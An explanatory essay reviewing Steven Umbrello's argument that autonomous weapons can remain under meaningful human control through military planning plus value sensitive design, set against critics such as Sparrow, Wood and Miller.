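# Steven Umbrello on Value Sensitive Design and Human Control of Autonomous Weapons

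## The dispute over autonomous weapons and Umbrello's proposal

Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, argues that people can keep some weapons under meaningful control even when no human approves or supervises the attack. He says military planning must confine what such a weapon does, and engineers must build it to respond to the reasons of the people responsible for it. He made the case in a paper, *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021), a doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), and a book, *Designed for Death* (2022).

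Most opponents of autonomous weapons think that human control ends when human involvement in the attack ends, and many want a ban. In his dissertation, Umbrello groups their objections into three kinds. The first is that machines cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of armed conflict (the international rules on conduct in war) require, such as that between soldiers and civilians. The second is that letting a machine kill a person offends human dignity, however well the machine performs. The third is that nobody will be held responsible when a machine kills wrongly. Umbrello's proposal mainly addresses the first and third. In the 2021 paper, he calls the dignity argument convincing and does not try to rebut it.

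### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This broad definition includes designs that are decades old. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a small turbine-powered munition that the US Air Force was developing. It would search an area of 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, and pick one of three warhead settings for the attack.

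In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, to the UK Parliament, Enemark contrasts the broad definition of autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in a similar form in 2021, with a stricter British one. The British definition reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Almost no existing system would qualify. Enemark presumes that the Ministry of Defence had this narrow definition in mind when it gave assurances that it neither operated nor planned such weapons.

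Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and supports a ban, offered something finer than a yes-or-no definition. He graded weapons by how much the human does, adapting the grades from research on how people supervise machines, as he explains in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). Umbrello takes the scale from a 2014 article of Sharkey's:

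1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Levels 4 and 5 fit the definition of an autonomous weapon because at both levels the attack goes ahead without human action. A level 5 weapon is fully autonomous, meaning that no human approves or supervises the attack. Campaigners object most to level 5. Umbrello also has doubts about level 4, because a person with a few seconds to veto an attack may not understand enough to do so.

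The scale covers little beyond who acts around the moment of attack. A weapon that searches for targets for ten minutes over empty sea and one that does so for a week over a city could both be rated level 5. Umbrello's argument starts with who chose the place, the time and the permitted targets, and who understood the machine, none of which the scale covers.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asks who should stand trial for a robot's war crime. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does so without any targeting error or confusion in its orders, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who bombed them for the same reason would face a war crimes charge.

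Sparrow holds that just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. One reason is that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision disrespects them by treating them like vermin. Another is practical, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a responsible person.

Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow also thinks it would be unfair to punish the commanding officer for the machine's choice of target, if the machine really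 does choose its own. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose where to land. To hold the machine itself responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that we would take as seriously as a person's.

His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but are too young to bear the blame. When a machine does wrongful harm and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004.

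Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the premise that the machine acts on ends of its own. He acknowledges this and says that ordinary "fire and forget" weapons raise only the ethical questions that other long-range weapons do. A critic can therefore deny that any foreseeable weapon chooses in the sense Sparrow's argument requires. A critic can also deny that responsibility has to rest on one person with direct control. Schulzke does so in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Umbrello's answer combines elements of both replies. He argues that military planners have already narrowed the weapon's choices before it takes off, and that its designers can answer for how it behaves within those limits.

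Sparrow grants that having a human approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, but he doubts that the solution would last. Air combat may become too fast for a person to decide in time, and an enemy can attack the communications link between the weapon and its overseer. Even with the link intact, a pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile is relying on a judgement made by someone or something else.

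### Meaningful human control

The demand that campaigners settled on dates from April 2013. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called on the British government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 is a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, and it was then hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as it announced in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). (Umbrello's dissertation dates the concept to 2014 and cites a later Article 36 paper; Miracchi (2021), in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, also gives 2013.)

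A British minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and judged that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that a promise of "human control" rules out nothing, because some human will always set some parameters of a mission. It therefore asked for "meaningful" human control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

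Three years later Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, reduced the demand to two premises:

- It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
- A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

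The second premise disqualifies even some weapons at level 3 of Sharkey's scale, where a human approves every attack. It also helps Umbrello, because if a human's presence does not guarantee control, one may wonder whether control is always lost when no human is present. But the premises alone do not establish that control can survive a human's absence, since they make understanding necessary but not sufficient. Roff and Moyes also require human legal judgement on each attack at the tactical level, and orders from higher commanders do not meet this requirement. Anyone who wants to locate control in military planning has to meet it or give a reason to reject it.

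The phrase "meaningful human control" stayed vague partly on purpose. Roff and Moyes explain that the details remained open to foster conversation and agreement. They treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that diplomats and others still have to work out what kind of control is necessary, and they expected the final line to be a political choice. The phrase also stayed vague because people repeated it carelessly. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Some readers took it to mean control over weapon systems, and others took it to mean control over particular functions of a weapon.

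Umbrello uses Sharkey's scale to show the confusion over the phrase. One state may read it as requiring levels 1 to 3, while another may read it as permitting level 4. Some writers see human control even at level 5, because programmers decided in advance how the weapon would pick its targets. Almost any weapon would pass under this last reading, so Umbrello needs a stricter test for his own conclusion about level 5 to be meaningful.

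### Value sensitive design

Umbrello uses value sensitive design for the engineering half of his proposal. This is a method for building stated human values into a technology from the start of its design. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it at the University of Washington, in the field of human-computer interaction, and Friedman published the first paper on it in 1996. She starts from the premise that technology is not value-neutral, because a design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, whether or not the designers considered them. Designers should therefore ask which values are at stake, and whose. The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but live with its effects. With a weapon, the operator is a direct stakeholder and the family living next to the target is an indirect one.

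Value sensitive design uses three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and revise as each informs the others. In conceptual investigations, they define the values, with help from the philosophical literature. In empirical ones, they find out what stakeholders care about and how they behave. In technical ones, they examine how the technology supports or obstructs those values. Umbrello describes an early case in which Friedman and her colleagues studied how web browsers handle cookies. They began with the value of informed consent and broke it into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then looked at how people deal with cookies in practice and arrived at eight design principles, including avoiding technical jargon and running field tests of whether users understand what they are agreeing to. The method exposes conflicts between values but has no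 agreed rule for settling them. That may be tolerable for cookies, but it is harder to accept for a weapon, whose makers are unlikely to consult the people it would be used against.

### From the 2019 paper to the book

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a short article for the journal *Delphi*, Umbrello (2019) first applied value sensitive design to weapons, and he took a bolder position than he has since. He favoured developing autonomous weapons. He expected fewer war crimes and casualties if machines replaced soldiers, and less trauma among troops and drone pilots. He opposed a moratorium or a ban, which he thought would only drive research to where nobody could monitor it. He argued that designers should instead use the method to turn the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's instructions on when it may fire) into technical requirements. He saw no need to program a weapon with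 a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

Umbrello names the task but does not carry it out. One of his examples is proportionality, the rule that the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 had already argued in 2013 that nobody can say at what point the harm becomes excessive and that each case requires a moral judgement. Umbrello does not show how an engineer would solve this problem. He also claims that programming in both sets of rules would bring the weapons under international governance. That is plausible for the laws of war, but less so for rules of engagement, because states write their own and Article 36 noted that Britain keeps its rules confidential. Umbrello also describes the stakeholders as primarily military, which fits poorly with a method in which designers are supposed to look for the people who never chose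 to be involved.

By 2021 Umbrello had dropped this advocacy. In his paper from that year, he states that he does not advocate developing fully autonomous weapons, and he asks what it would take to control one. He combines operational control, which comes from military planning, with design control, which depends on how engineers build the weapon and who understands it. If a weapon meets strict conditions at both levels, he argues, its full autonomy is no longer a problem in itself and may even increase human control. He still rejects a blanket ban, though he now allows that bans on specific types of weapon might work. His position is more demanding than in 2019, when he required only that the rules be built into the machine. He now also requires identifiable people to understand the weapon and answer for what it does.

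The dissertation, which he completed at Turin in November 2021, incorporates the paper and adds a practical second part. The first part deals with control. The second adapts value sensitive design to systems that learn, drawing on an article Umbrello wrote with the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, and applies the adapted method to an autonomous weapon. Umbrello calls the project a "middle path" and declines to endorse or condemn the weapons, which he thinks are more likely than not to arrive.

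*Designed for Death* followed in 2022. According to the publisher's description, Umbrello asks which types of killer robots may be legally and ethically acceptable, when they would be, and how to design them. The chapter titles name many of the same topics as the dissertation: autonomy, systems thinking, value sensitive design and its revision, and meaningful human control. The publisher offers the foreword and preface as free downloads, but the dissertation, which is free in its entirety, is the most complete statement of the proposal available without charge.

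## Testing whether a weapon is under meaningful human control

The 2021 paper by Umbrello contains a test for control, although he does not set it out as one. A weapon has to pass at both the operational level (military planning) and the design level, and the argument comes down to five premises:

1. Before an attack, planners fix the target, the area, the weapon and the civilian harm they will accept, so whoever carries out the attack decides little.
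2. Control over the attack therefore lies with the military organisation, and not with the person who releases the weapon.
3. Engineers can build a weapon that responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people.
4. At least one person who designs or uses the weapon can understand what it does and recognise their own responsibility for it.
5. A weapon that meets the conditions at both levels is under meaningful human control, even if nobody approves or supervises the attack.

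We can look at real missions to check how much planners settle in advance. Whether a weapon responds to reasons, and whether anyone understands it, varies by weapon. The claims that an organisation can hold control, and that passing at both levels is enough, are philosophical.

### What a pilot decides in an air strike

The evidence about planning comes from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting. Her *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) examines how human control works in military practice. She had already described its main example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post from a project for which she talked to more than 50 practitioners. In the example, an F-16 pilot drops GPS-guided bombs on a military compound at night, through heavy cloud and rain.

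Before take-off the pilot receives a briefing package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the intended point of impact and the weather forecast. The estimate is low, provided that everyone takes the planned precautions. The mission then has six steps:

1. Find: the pilot flies to the "weapon's envelope", the area from which the bomb can reach the target. The coordinates are already in the system, so this is mostly navigation.
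2. Fix: this step is for positively identifying the target. The pilot normally can't see the compound in this weather and relies on the aircraft's systems and the planners' earlier approval.
3. Track: the compound does not move, so the pilot just keeps flying towards the envelope.
4. Target: this step is for considering the law, civilian harm and the risk to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done so, and the pilot only has to load the target data.
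5. Engage: the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates.
6. Assess: the pilot can see little of the damage, so other people may have to find out what the bomb did.

At no point does the pilot gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law.

Ekelhof does not decide whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. One can argue that the pilot merely obeys a computer's cue, or that the pilot knowingly releases a particular weapon on a known target, with enough information to trust that the strike is lawful. She thinks it is better to ask whether the military organisation can ensure control over the critical decisions, and describes control as "distributed" among people who work at different stages.

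Umbrello goes further and denies that the pilot's control is meaningful, because the pilot lacks a clear awareness of the situation. He places control with the military as a "supraindividual agent", an organisation that acts as a single agent, and adds that replacing such a pilot with a machine seems benign. Ekelhof draws no such conclusion. She even doubts that meaningful human control is the best way to describe the human role, so Umbrello bases his account of the concept on a case that she used to question it.

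The case is a problem for people who want a human to make a legal judgement on each attack at the tactical level, as Roff and Moyes did in 2016. An ordinary piloted strike might fail that standard, since the lawyers and the commander made their judgement during planning. In a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff takes a broad view of human control as the set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. Planning is part of control on this view, but it doesn't follow that planning is enough.

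I think the bigger problem for Umbrello is that people chose the compound in Ekelhof's example. A machine that flew this mission would not count as an autonomous weapon on the usual definition, because humans had already selected its target. The example shows that a pilot adds little once planners have picked the target, but it doesn't show that planners keep the same control when they give a weapon a description of permitted targets and let it search. Umbrello needs the design level to argue that they keep it.

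### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), proposed the design-level conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and know that they ought to help, but still be unable to go outside. Their behaviour comes from their own mind but does not respond to the reason they recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

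Their first condition is tracking. The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain this with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children near a target. The system tracks the presence of children only if both of these statements are true:

- If children were there, the system would indicate that they were.
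- If children were not there, the system would not indicate that they were.

The system must also act on the commander's reasons, a condition called tracking. If the presence of children would be a reason for her to call off the attack, the weapon must hold its fire when children are present. A good record does not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. But it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

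Their second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, (a) what it can do and what effects it may have, and (b) that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person has to satisfy both parts. Suppose that the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. There is then a responsibility gap, even if everyone is acting in good faith.

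Neither condition requires good motives, so a weapon can meet both and still be used for a crime. A commander might carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her bad reasons and she is plainly culpable. They also present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, which leaves open whether the two are enough. Umbrello needs them to be enough, at least in combination with planning.

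A kill switch alone satisfies neither the tracing condition nor the tracking condition. Umbrello points out that a commander who can watch a weapon and shut it down may still not understand why it does what it does, which leaves tracing unsatisfied. The switch also does little for tracking, because it makes the weapon respond to only one command, and only if somebody notices a reason to stop and acts in time. In his dissertation, Umbrello adds that a kill switch isn't required, since a fully autonomous weapon could in principle follow people's reasons closely enough that nobody needs to be able to intervene.

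Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were less optimistic about the robots of 2018. They thought a robot that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They did not rule out that future weapons could be under such control, if people used them only for the right kind of operation.

### Why Umbrello wants both levels

Mark Roorda argued that planning alone can keep an autonomous weapon under control, as long as commanders follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require commanders to assess a weapon without making them able to do so. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider, including how well the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately,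 and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Umbrello agrees that without the design level, planners are choosing an opaque lethal tool and may choose badly.

Design alone fails for a different reason. Engineers do not know which targets, limits and aims the weapon must respond to unless planners supply them, and even a well-built weapon has no settled purpose until someone gives it a mission.

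Umbrello claims that more autonomy can mean more control. His dissertation explains this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which are immediate intentions such as calling off a strike when new intelligence arrives, from distal reasons, which are longer-term aims such as obeying the laws of armed conflict. Direct human control serves proximal reasons well because the weapon fires when the operator wants it to, but the operator's momentary intentions can defeat the longer-term aims. A more capable machine might serve those aims more reliably.

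Umbrello claims that extra automation increases control only if it makes the weapon more responsive to reasons. He takes the idea from research on self-driving vehicles, and his military example is the Reaper drone, which can take off, land and navigate without direct human control. Those abilities are little evidence that a machine can avoid excessive civilian harm, which he admits is much harder to design for. His list of proximal reasons for a *fully* autonomous weapon also includes calling off a strike and ordering a return to base. A weapon can respond to those only if someone is following events and can contact it, which comes close to the supervision that a level 5 weapon is supposed to operate without.

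### When a weapon kills civilians

Umbrello applies the test to the standard objection that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians. Suppose planners send a weapon to attack military vehicles in a marked area and judge that up to two civilian deaths would be proportionate.

In one variant, the weapon kills one civilian. Umbrello does not consider this a loss of control, because people judged proportionality beforehand and investigators can trace the death to the briefing. If the planners were wrong to accept two deaths, they must be held accountable.

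In another variant, the weapon kills five people because the planners used an old map and missed a shelter. Umbrello only hints at this variant when he says that civilian deaths can be traced to the briefing information. The weapon seems to have done what the planners asked, which would put them at fault. But tracking covers facts in the world as well as intentions, so if we expected the weapon to notice people in a shelter, it failed too. Whether this is a planning error or a design failure depends on what the weapon was supposed to detect, which somebody has to decide before the mission.

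In the last variant, the planning is sound, but the weapon breaches its limits by attacking a bus. Umbrello calls this "technical recalcitrance". Investigators would then check the weapon's history to see whether its makers had designed it to be "maximally responsive" to the intentions of the people responsible for it. If they had not, the weapon was not under meaningful human control, it was not a legitimate choice for the mission, and deploying it was unlawful.

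The 2021 paper contains a slip here. It says that in such a case the weapon "was under" meaningful human control, but it should say "was not", because the next sentence calls the deployment unlawful, which makes sense only with the negative. Umbrello corrects this in the dissertation, where he writes that the weapon "cannot be said to be under" such control.

Umbrello doesn't discuss the case where the makers did everything they could and the weapon attacked the bus anyway. Since his question is about the design, the weapon would apparently pass. That seems wrong to me, because a weapon can be as responsive as current engineering allows and still not be responsive enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in practice we may need to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be for a given purpose, but Umbrello doesn't name one.

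### Can the test clear a weapon in advance?

In the bus case, the investigation starts after people have died. A test that could be used only then would help courts but not commanders, who might deploy a weapon in good faith and learn later that doing so was unlawful. Umbrello clearly wants more than this, since he says planners must consider a weapon's responsiveness when they choose it for a mission.

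A military can apply parts of the test in advance. It can check whether planners have set limits, and it can question commanders and engineers to find out whether any of them understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Tracking is harder to test because it concerns what the weapon would do in situations that have not happened yet, and testers can try only some of them. A clear failure in a trial is strong evidence against a weapon, but a run of successes may only mean that the trials did not include the situations in which it fails.

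Tight planning makes testing easier. A weapon operating for an hour over open sea will meet far fewer kinds of situation than one sent over a city, so testers can cover more of the situations that matter. I think this is the best argument for combining the two levels, although Umbrello does not put it this way. It also means that testers could only clear a weapon for a particular kind of mission.

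### Control through limits alone

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Umbrello's without the tracking condition. He argues that people can control a weapon that nobody can guide or override after launch, if they set suitable limits beforehand and know how to use it. Some limits are physical, such as a five-mile range, which keeps a weapon from attacking a city fifty miles away. Others restrict when and where the weapon attacks, or which sensor readings it needs before it fires. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from construction sites and farmland, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving.

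Wood objects to tracking because we control many things that do not respond to our moral reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to visit, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat has no access to that reason. He also imagines a smarter thermostat that learns to keep the room at what *feels* like 72°F to him. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood thinks the thermostat was under his control throughout and that he simply forgot his obligations. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons.

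Defenders of tracking can partly answer Wood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allow that a system may ignore important moral reasons as long as it responds to those of the person who deploys it. They could say that the thermostat tracks the only reason Wood gave it. But this reply makes tracking so easy to satisfy that it excludes few weapons. If they insist that the thermostat should have responded to the colleague's illness, Wood's example counts against them.

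Wood's own standard also has a drawback, which is that it separates control of a weapon from control of its effects, whereas Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. If the anti-tank weapon destroys a bulldozer, Wood would say that a user who knew of the risk was still in control. Umbrello would say that the weapon was not under control if its makers could have made it respond better. Wood's limits are much easier to inspect before a mission, but they guarantee less. He also assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

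Wood then distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out a user's decisions, from "will-offloading" systems, to which users delegate decisions. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. An officer who routinely defers to it may approve every strike without controlling any of them, while someone who carefully plans the use of an unsupervised weapon has made the decision personally. Umbrello could accept all of this, since he also denies that a human's presence guarantees control.

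### Can a collective hold control?

Umbrello assigns control to the military as an organisation, and in the dissertation he extends this to the "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed forces and the firms that build their weapons. This is a convenient answer to the worry that so many people contribute that no one is responsible, but it could also obscure the role of individuals within those organisations.

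In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Seumas Miller (2025) offers an account of collective responsibility that we can use to check whether a weapon is under meaningful human control. He defines collective responsibility as the joint responsibility of individual people. They share it when each intentionally does their part to achieve an end that all of them have, and that each has only because the others do. In his example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the video and confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are jointly morally responsible for the killing. An institution may also be liable to punishment, but only because its members are jointly responsible.

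Miller's view supports Umbrello on one point. He doubts that autonomous weapons create a *moral* responsibility gap. In his view, commanders and politicians who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the harm it does, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share that responsibility. Where institutional or legal responsibility is missing, he thinks institutions can often create it by redesigning people's roles.

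But Miller's account fits a drone crew far better than a military-industrial complex. An engineer who wrote recognition software for a contractor years ago may never have shared a goal with the commander who launches the weapon today. Tracing is stricter still, because it requires one person who both understands the weapon and recognises their own responsibility. An organisation can supply reasons for a weapon to track, in the form of laws, orders and policies, but it fails the tracing condition if no single person in it meets both requirements. So to show that the collective has control, Umbrello needs to identify at least one person in it who does.

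Miller offers a solution to the problem of responsibility but would still prohibit any weapon that humans cannot override once they have activated it. He argues that machines cannot recognise moral reasons and can at best follow non-moral stand-ins for them, such as a rule to shoot only at armed figures in a certain uniform. He doubts that such stand-ins will ever match a competent human's judgement in a real war. Umbrello can reply that a weapon doesn't have to understand a reason, because tracking only requires its behaviour to vary with that reason. The dispute is then about whether the stand-ins can be good enough for a narrow mission, and neither author offers evidence from an actual weapon.

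Miller's distinction between supervised and unsupervised weapons is not entirely secure. He allows that a supervised weapon might be justified against a single attacker even when its operator has no time for an informed decision to override it, if a successful attack would kill a great many civilians. Human supervision adds very little in that case. Still, his position exposes a gap in Umbrello's argument. Miller can say who is responsible for an unsupervised weapon, but he thinks using it is inconsistent with meaningful human control. If he is right, identifying the people who would answer for a wrongful attack does not establish that they controlled the weapon, and Umbrello's case depends on whether engineers can make weapons that meet the tracking condition.

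## Designing a weapon so that people keep control

Umbrello wants engineers to use value sensitive design to build a weapon that meets the tracking condition. The method assumes that designers know what they are putting into a system, but with machine learning they often don't, because the system learns its rules from data. Umbrello therefore revises the method before applying it to a weapon.

### Why machine learning makes the method harder

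Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for closer scrutiny. To avoid bias, the designers can leave out ethnicity and postal codes, which may stand in for ethnicity, and check that the training examples are representative. The network may still learn a biased pattern that nobody intended, and inspecting the network may not reveal it.

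Besides this problem of opacity, a system that keeps learning can lose a value its designers gave it. Umbrello and van de Poel call this "disembodying" the value. A weapon could have both problems. For example, its classifier might recognise military trucks by the roads they usually drive on, and its behaviour might change after engineers retrain it on images from a new region.

Umbrello and van de Poel make three changes to the method:

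- They adopt seven "AI for social good" principles, from work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, as norms. One is to test a system in small steps, in ways that could expose its failures. Others concern explaining the system to its users, letting users choose how far it intervenes, and keeping its categories meaningful to people.
- They separate the values a design should promote from those it should respect. Designers should achieve the former as far as possible and treat the latter as limits that they must not cross.
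- They extend the design process over the system's whole life, so that designers keep monitoring it and redesign it when it drifts away from its values.

The norms form the middle layer of a value hierarchy, a diagram that links each value to norms and each norm to technical requirements.

Umbrello and van de Poel's 2021 article illustrates their method with a German app that collected health data during the COVID-19 pandemic, not with a weapon. They applied the method only after the app's release, and took the values to promote from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In his dissertation, Umbrello replaces these goals with the laws of armed conflict.

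The replacement oddly turns the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets into something to achieve "as much as possible". That wording makes sense for promoting good health, but this duty is a legal limit on every attack. The revised method does treat explicability (making the system understandable and someone accountable for it) as a strict limit, and it would be more natural to treat the duty as one too.

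### The four phases applied to an aerial weapon

The revised method has four phases, which designers repeat as they learn more. Umbrello works through them for a fully autonomous aircraft.

To understand the context, designers ask why anyone wants the weapon. Umbrello's reasons include getting human operators out of dangerous areas and saving money without losing effectiveness. He says the context also determines which values take priority. He suggests that designers may set distinction aside here in favour of military necessity and proportionality, because the planners' briefing already deals with distinction.

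**Values.** From the laws of armed conflict, Umbrello takes distinction, proportionality, military necessity and limitation, which restricts the means of warfare. He leaves proportionality judgements to the planners. From a European Union expert group he takes four values for AI, and adapts them to weapons. Preventing harm, or nonmaleficence, can't mean doing no harm at all, so he interprets it mainly as knowing what the weapon can and cannot do. Fairness partly becomes distinction again. Respect for human autonomy covers both the weapon's responsiveness to reasons and the limits that planners set. Explicability requires at least one accountable person who understands the system. (Umbrello calls this part of the tracking condition, but by his own definitions it belongs to tracing.)

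The last group of values comes from the stakeholders. Umbrello counts manufacturers as direct stakeholders, so that they can't leave all the responsibility to commanders. He also wants the weapon to respond to the manufacturers' economic reasons, and thinks good engineering and regulation can reconcile these with the law.

**Design requirements.** Umbrello draws two value hierarchies, both starting with distinction as the value to promote. The table shows each hierarchy from left to right.

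| Hierarchy | Value to respect | Norm | Technical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nonmaleficence | Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Model validation; adversarial testing; real-time monitoring for drift, with continuous integration of changes |
| First | Explicability | Explanations suited to the user; transparent purposes | An interface for recourse; explanations of predictions with the tools LIME and SHAP |
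| First | Explicability | Categories that make sense to people | A dictionary of variables and datasets |
| Second | Respect for human autonomy | Interventions suited to the user | Manual override or a kill switch, both on site and remote; an interface for recourse, with monitoring panels |
| Second | Respect for human autonomy | Categories that make sense to people | Interpretable models; attention to model complexity; a dictionary of variables and datasets |

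Engineers validate a model by checking it on data it was not trained on. In adversarial testing, they try to fool it. Schraagen (2024) notes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that small changes to an image can easily fool a neural network. Adversarial testing therefore matters for weapons, because an enemy has good reason to look for such changes. Monitoring for drift means watching for signs that conditions no longer resemble those the model learned from.

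Umbrello wants prototypes tested in trials that start with mock-ups and grow in size, as drug trials do, and he suggests war games. If the weapon doesn't behave as intended, engineers can recall and modify it while few are in use. Umbrello rejects the view of William Roper, a former US Air Force acquisition chief, that letting an AI system start "doing and learning" is better than studying it first.

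Monitoring is harder for weapons than for apps. To know that a classifier has started to mistake buses for troop carriers, somebody has to find out what the weapon hit, and in the air strike Ekelhof describes, the pilot could see little of the damage. After each modification, engineers must also repeat some of their tests, and the people responsible must learn how the weapon now behaves.

### Where the design is incomplete

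Umbrello contradicts himself about distinction. In the context phase he says designers may leave distinction to the briefing, but he later puts it at the top of both hierarchies. The second position is better because a weapon that searches for its own targets has to tell a military truck from a civilian one after the briefing.

The hierarchies also include validation but don't set an acceptable error rate. An example that is not Umbrello's shows why this matters. Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. Its classifier flags 99% of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and 1% of the civilian ones (its false-positive rate).

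- Military vehicles flagged: 0.99 × 50 = 49.5
- Civilian vehicles flagged: 0.01 × 950 = 9.5
- Civilian share of all flagged vehicles: 9.5 ÷ 59 ≈ 16%

About one in six of the flagged vehicles is civilian, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones. If only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same classifier would flag about 15, and two-thirds of them would be civilian. Engineers therefore can't say how safe the weapon is without knowing where planners will send it, and planners can't choose a safe area without knowing both error rates. This supports Umbrello's claim that control needs both levels, but his hierarchies don't require engineers and planners to exchange these numbers.

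People can also misread such figures. In Verdiesen and Dignum's *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (2022), a panel of experts discussed a weapon that identified enemy fighters with "99% confidence". An expert in computer vision thought this too uncertain, while military participants without that expertise thought it made the system more reliable. A confidence score for one identification also differs from an error rate over many, so planners have another reason to ask what the number means.

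The explanation tools in the first hierarchy are meant to help with this. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each contributed. Either might reveal that a classifier meant to recognise wolves was detecting snow instead.

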